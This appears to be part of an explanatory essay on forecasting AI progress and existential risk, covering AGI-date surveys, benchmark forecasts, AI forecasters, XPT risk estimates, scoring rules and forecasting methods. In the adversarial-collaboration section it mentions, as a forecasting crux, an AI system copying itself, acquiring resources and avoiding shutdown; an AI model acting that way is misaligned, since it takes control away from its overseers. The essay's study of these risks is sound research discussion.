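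The number of misses also overstates the evidence against forecasters. Better models tend to raise scores on many tests at once, so someone who underestimated AI progress in general would have missed all four AI results in the XPT, which is closer to one error than to four. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If one underlying cause drove them all, the chance could be as high as 2.3 percent, the lowest of the four probabilities. For the experts, the two figures are 1 in 500 and 8.6 percent.

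Correlation does not fully explain the errors, because forecasters on Metaculus, in the XPT and in LEAP underestimated benchmark scores in different years, and the later groups could have learned from the earlier ones. The AI Digest respondents, who followed the field closely and had recent scores available, came close on most benchmarks and overestimated one. Benchmark questions a year ahead therefore seem to lie inside the Goldilocks zone, but a good general forecasting record has not been enough to answer them well.

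### The date of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that matches or beats people at most intellectual work. In the LEAP survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined it as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional from 2025 on at least 90 percent of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. A footnote to the post about the survey sets a different standard, requiring a system to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

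The institute asked experts and superforecasters for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it did. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a probability of 80 percent. Assuming such agreement is reached, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts gave a 25 percent chance that it would come by 2039 and a 75 percent chance that it would come by 2065.

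These dates are easy to misread because they leave out the 20 percent chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Combining the experts' medians gives an overall chance of AGI of 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, and the chance reaches 50 percent in about 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

Other forecasts are much earlier. On November 25, 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg uses the term for a system that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do, a much weaker requirement than beating 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation.

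The weaker definition cannot explain the whole gap, and the choice of forecasters seems to matter at least as much. The AI Digest survey asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, apparently including physical tasks. That is harder to achieve than LEAP's version of AGI, yet half of the respondents expected it by 2030.

No one can score these forecast dates yet, and there are reasons to doubt that forecasting skill extends to them. Nobody has built AGI, so there is no base rate, and forecasters disagree about which past technologies it resembles. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the article that presented the XPT's first results, that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

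AI may also speed up its own development. Suppose AGI is 20 years away at today's pace of research, and AI starts to speed up that research in five years. If it doubles the pace, the remaining 15 years of work take 7.5, and AGI arrives after 12.5 years. If it makes research ten times faster, AGI arrives after 6.5 years. Past growth rates are little help in judging which of these is more likely. Treisman thinks expertise depends on regularity, which a process that changes its own causes lacks.

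Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that forecasting works best with clear definitions, which take a lot of work to write for AI. LEAP avoids this problem by letting a panel decide, and one XPT question does so by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent. A panel vote gives the question a clear answer, but forecasters then have to predict the opinions of future panelists as well as the technology, and the panel must still exist in 2050.

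Another approach, which Sempere discusses, is to replace one vague question with several precise ones that overlap. Some of these can be answered within a year, such as questions about METR's time horizon, the revenue of AI companies or the share of work tasks that people do with AI. LEAP already asks about all three, and also asks when an AI system will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037, so the public's forecast could prove too late within a few years.

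People who forecast AI benchmark scores accurately will not necessarily be the best at forecasting when AGI will arrive. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on benchmarks as those who expected them later. Epoch AI explains that two people can agree about future scores and disagree about what the scores mean for work outside the test. Benchmark performance has sometimes been more closely linked to other abilities than expected. Todd had thought that AI might master problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, well before it had new mathematical ideas, but both happened in the same year.

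Long-run expectations about AI also change quickly. LEAP asked panelists in 2025 and again nine months later how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters started lower and moved further, which is consistent with people learning from recent surprises. It is not yet known whether the new estimates are better than the old ones.

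### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts themselves. ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani, Tetlock and colleagues introduced, compares the systems' accuracy with that of superforecasters. Half of its questions come from regularly updated data, such as economic series and stock prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This means that the test failed to detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that the two are equal. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. The institute also warned that its comparison uses human forecasts from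 2024 and becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected to the comparison. Its response, *Not So Fast*, points out that the human forecasts came from a single exercise in July 2024 in which superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts, and the Good Judgment Project found that teams beat individuals. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but the institute conceded that the data was old and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

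Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they receive with the questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark's data, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than those prices and that none did demonstrably better. The benchmark's own baseline models scored about 68 on its index when they saw the price and 51.5 when they did not. Always answering 50 percent would score 50, and repeating the price would score about 71. The superforecasters also saw the prices and, after the same correction for multiple tests, did not do demonstrably better than the prices either.

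In summer 2026, Metaculus's ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The difference was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though the professionals still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked people and AI systems individually. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

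These results cover short horizons. The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament, for example, all concerned events between January and May 2026. ForecastBench's superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so comparisons with them cannot yet cover horizons longer than about two and a half years.

AI forecasters may also lose much of their advantage on questions about AGI. Drawing on work with an AI forecasting company, de Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a system can do a week's research in half an hour and base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. There are no such frequencies for AGI. Alexander describes AI systems as equal to top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but those systems also underestimated AI progress and gave the same 5 percent forecast as the humans for a Millennium Prize Problem.

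AI systems' future forecasting scores could show where the Goldilocks zone ends. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes two possibilities. If the best humans are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, AI systems will level off at or slightly above human accuracy. If the systems keep improving well past that point, some questions that now look inherently unpredictable were only too hard for people. Either result would come from questions that resolve soon, since an AI system's forecast about 2050 can't be checked any sooner than a person's.

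## Forecasts of existential risk and the case for trusting good short-range forecasters

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparable, irreversible loss of humanity's future. Questions about such events differ about as much as possible from those on which Tetlock measured forecasting skill. The horizon is often a century, there is no base rate, and nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction. But governments and donors still have to decide how much to spend on prevention, and some want a numerical estimate of the risk.

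### The XPT's estimates for 2100

The XPT asked its superforecasters and domain experts about two kinds of disaster. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10 percent of the world's population within five years, and extinction meant the end of the species. The median estimates, from the tournament's report and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks*", were:

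| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

The groups were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but as a ratio they disagreed almost as much about extinction from nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the dispute may be about how fragile the world is in general.

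Four months of paid debate changed hardly any minds, even among the most active participants. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proven wrong soon. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and overestimated how worried other participants were. This might explain why the debate stalled, but it does not show who was wrong, since skeptics can look for confirmation too.

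The format may also have contributed. Former participants recalled slow written exchanges with anonymous teammates, and one often waited more than a week for a reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters, and many members of that movement consider AI an existential risk. Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend heavily on how a question is worded. When the researchers asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on people used to working with probabilities, but the tournament did not test this.

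### Should superforecasters get more weight?

The argument for siding with the superforecasters has three steps:

1. Superforecasters are more accurate than domain experts on questions that researchers have scored.
2. The habits behind that accuracy, such as starting from base rates and updating in small steps, also help with distant and unprecedented events.
3. Superforecasters' estimates of existential risk therefore deserve more weight.

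The claim about accuracy is weaker than it sounds. The Good Judgment Project mainly showed that superforecasters beat other volunteers. In Luisa Rodriguez's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says only that ordinary people matched or perhaps beat experts in some domains. In the XPT, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and the experts were more accurate on AI questions.

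The claim about habits is harder to test. Sempere suspects that short-range forecasting teaches people to expect slow change, which usually works over a few months but may fail over decades. Forecasters would have trouble noticing this, because long-range questions give them little feedback. If a worldwide disaster has a 2 percent chance each year, there is about a 36 percent chance that 50 years will pass without one. If that happens, a forecaster who says 0 percent every year will have a better record throughout than one who correctly says 2 percent.

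The forecaster Clay Graubard objects that Tetlock originally answered skeptics by pointing to the Goldilocks zone, and that existential risk lies well outside it. In a complex system, small errors in a forecaster's assumptions can have large effects. Before the 2016 US presidential election, FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton about a 71 percent chance of winning and HuffPost gave her 98 percent, largely because they treated errors in state polls differently. Graubard thinks that after several steps that each rest on such assumptions, a forecast of 10 percent would mean much the same as one of 85 percent.

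Another forecaster, Eli Lifland, emphasizes subject knowledge more than distance in time. Nobody would ask a superforecaster rather than a grandmaster for the best chess move, even though choosing a move involves a forecast. Specialist knowledge adds less in geopolitics, and Lifland is unsure where long-range AI questions fall between the two. The study of nuclear proliferation gives some support to his emphasis on subject knowledge, since the people who forecast well 25 years ahead were specialists.

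The XPT provides a more direct test. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so relying on the most accurate participants would not have led to distinctly higher or lower estimates.

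Despite this result, short-range skill may still be useful for judging existential risk. Only 38 questions had resolved, so the accuracy scores were noisy, which pushes a correlation toward zero. Most participants were also selected because they were good forecasters or knew a relevant subject, and a wider range of ability might have revealed a pattern. But the claim that accuracy on short-range questions favors low risk estimates needs other evidence.

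Good forecasters outside the tournament disagree too. Sempere notes that Samotsvety, Sempere's own forecasting group, expects more dramatic change from AI than the XPT's superforecasters did. Deferring to skilled forecasters can therefore lead to different conclusions depending on which ones we ask.

Tetlock and colleagues give the Meliorists' reply to such doubts. To give a good track record no weight, one would have to be certain that some break with the past had wiped out all its value, and people who are that certain tend to be poor forecasters. This is a fair argument for giving track records some weight, but it doesn't establish that the weight should be large, and on AI the available record slightly favors the experts.

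Even if we gave the superforecasters' forecast a large weight, the combined estimate would stay above it. A simple average of 3 percent and their 0.38 percent is 1.7 percent. Giving the superforecasters three times as much weight lowers it to about 1.0 percent, which is still more than twice their own estimate. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, with equal weights, gives 1.1 percent, so changing the formula lowers the combined estimate about as much as tripling the superforecasters' weight.

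### Why scoring cannot settle the dispute

If AI has not caused human extinction by 2100, the experts' forecast of 3 percent will have a Brier score of 0.03² = 0.0009, and the superforecasters' forecast of 0.38 percent will score about 0.00001. The difference is less than 0.001. When an ordinary event happens, the difference in score between a 50 percent forecast and a 60 percent forecast is about a hundred times larger.

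Tetlock and colleagues recommend a different measure for disasters, the logarithmic score. It is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is better. Like the Brier score, it rewards people for reporting what they believe. But the worst possible Brier score is 1, while the logarithmic penalty is infinite for a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that happens, which discourages people from rounding small risks down to zero.

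| Outcome | Score | 3% forecast | 0.38% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extinction from AI | Brier | 0.0009 | 0.00001 |
| No extinction from AI | Logarithmic | 0.030 | 0.004 |
| Extinction from AI | Brier | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Extinction from AI | Logarithmic | 3.51 | 5.57 |

The logarithmic score separates the forecasts more clearly, but mainly if humanity goes extinct, when nobody would be left to calculate it. The difference between two logarithmic scores also shows how strongly an outcome supports one forecast over the other. Survival supports the 0.38 percent forecast over the 3 percent forecast by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two forecasts would end up 50.7 percent confident in the lower one.

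Now suppose that we could run the century many times and that 3 percent was the right figure. The average evidence from each run, on the logarithmic scale, would be

0.03 × ln(0.03/0.0038) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.9962) ≈ 0.036.

Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to a log likelihood ratio of ln(20), or about 3.0. We get only one run, but if 3 percent was right, it would take about 83 independent runs on average to produce evidence that strong against 0.38 percent. If 0.38 percent was right, equally strong evidence against 3 percent would take about 160 runs.

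A single event can also ruin a good forecasting record. In 1997 Tetlock asked the forecasters in the proliferation study how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation experts gave an average of 11 percent for the next 25 years, and the generalists gave 18 percent. No such attack took place, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years. The experts' average Brier score rose from 0.01 to 0.85 and the generalists' from 0.06 to 0.73, which put the generalists ahead.

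The authors warn that this will happen whenever the best forecasters take a risk less seriously than everyone else and the disaster then occurs. They add that nobody can tell in hindsight whether the true risk of nuclear war was 5 percent a year or a billion times smaller. The experts' better record does not help with the more distant future either, because both groups put the risk over 100 years at about 40 percent.

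### Reciprocal scoring

The Forecasting Research Institute and its collaborators have tried several ways to compensate for the lack of feedback on long-range forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, researchers split skilled forecasters at random into separate teams and reward each team for predicting the other's median forecast. The researchers can compare the answers within days instead of waiting until 2100.

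The method assumes that a team's best guess about what other careful forecasters will say is its own best guess about the truth. This holds only if the teams cannot collude or settle on an answer that takes no thought. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) discusses ground rules intended to prevent both.

There is some evidence that reciprocal scoring works on ordinary questions. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to this method and others to normal scoring against real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group.

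But this shows only that reciprocal scoring makes people try about as hard as normal scoring does. If both teams share a mistaken belief, such as that technology always changes society slowly, they will predict each other's forecasts perfectly and be rewarded for it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede that agreement between teams "is no guarantee of truth". They also projected, but did not show, that accuracy would fall more slowly under reciprocal scoring than under normal scoring as questions reach further into the future.

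The XPT included a similar measure, and the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. The lower estimates may reflect better judgment, or people with moderate views may find it easier to guess what others think, in which case the result is weak evidence about AI.

### Adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. People who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find evidence that would change their minds. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The other 11 participants were domain experts concerned about AI, whom the institute found through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

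They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent during the project, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Debate was not the main reason for this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

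The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. These usually had to resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, who disagreed by 22.7 percentage points, learning the answer would reduce the gap by an expected 1.2 points, or about 5 percent.

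The figure is so low partly because the skeptics thought such a finding very unlikely. Karger says in the interview that they gave it about a 1 percent chance, but that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. Several cruxes together might explain more of the gap, but the study could not show how much more because participants were not asked how their answers would be related.

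The two sides agreed on more than their estimates for 2100 suggest. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. For the next thousand years, the skeptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics did not expect this until 2450.

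Much of the disagreement is therefore about what happens between 2030 and 2100, and the questions the participants studied resolve too early to settle it. The disagreement also reflects different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which is the habit Sempere worries about. The concerned group began from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The project didn't test which starting point is better. We also don't know whether the participants will update as they predicted when the questions resolve.

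### Conditional trees

A conditional tree links a distant outcome to earlier events. Forecasters estimate how likely each earlier event is and how likely the final outcome would be with and without it. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested the method on AI risk in *Conditional Trees*. The study involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalists, according to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which opened some of the resulting questions to the public. The final question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

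Suppose that a forecaster sees a 5 percent risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. An indicator, such as a dangerous ability in a safety test, has a 30 percent chance of appearing by 2030. If it appears, the forecaster will raise the risk to 12 percent, and if it doesn't, will lower it to 2 percent. These numbers are consistent because

0.30 × 12% + 0.70 × 2% = 5%.

The possible rises and falls in the forecaster's estimate cancel out on average, but the expected size of the change is 4.2 percentage points (0.30 × 7 + 0.70 × 3). A useless indicator would leave the estimate at 5 percent whatever it showed. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock use the example of whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series.

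They also propose an "evidence ratio" for comparing indicators, which is roughly the difference between the average forecasts on the two branches divided by how much forecasters disagree within each branch. If a group's averages were 12 and 2 percent and the standard deviation within each branch was 4 points, the ratio would be 2.5. A high ratio means the forecasters think the indicator matters and largely agree about what it would mean.

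By 2030 researchers will know whether the indicator appeared, and with enough indicators they can score forecasts like the 30 percent, but they won't be able to check the conditional forecasts of 12 and 2 percent. Another forecaster could give the same 30 percent but think the indicator hardly matters, and seeing it appear would not show who was right. A group can also agree on a tree that leaves out the most dangerous path. People can use conditional trees to see what to watch for and how they said they would revise their forecasts, but the link between the indicator and the catastrophe remains a judgment.

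### Should governments use these probabilities?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say a trustworthy probability can come from past frequencies, as in car insurance, or from a well-tested theory of how the event happens. Neither exists for extinction from AI, so forecasters must rely on personal judgment, and since nobody has a track record on such events, their estimates are guesses that look more precise than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number from a panel of forecasters does not provide any.

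Karger answers that policymakers rely on forecasts whether or not they state them. A legislator who holds a hearing on extinction from AI has already assumed that the risk is large enough to matter. If forecasters write down their probabilities, others can see where the forecasters disagree and track how their opinions change, as economists have done with surveys of expected inflation since the 1960s. Karger accepts that officials struggle to act on an unexplained number, and that researchers do not yet know how best to ask about very small probabilities.

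This is a good reason to publish the estimates, but it does not make either one accurate enough for a cost-benefit calculation. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.38 percent risk of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths, and a 3 percent risk means 240 million. Either figure would justify spending far more on cheap precautions such as safety testing, so that decision hardly depends on which group is right. Some of the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration similarly said that even a 1 percent risk would be much too high.

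The objection is strongest for costly measures, such as halting AI development for years, because an eightfold difference in estimated risk could determine whether they are justified. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. Governments can choose such policies without first deciding whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters.
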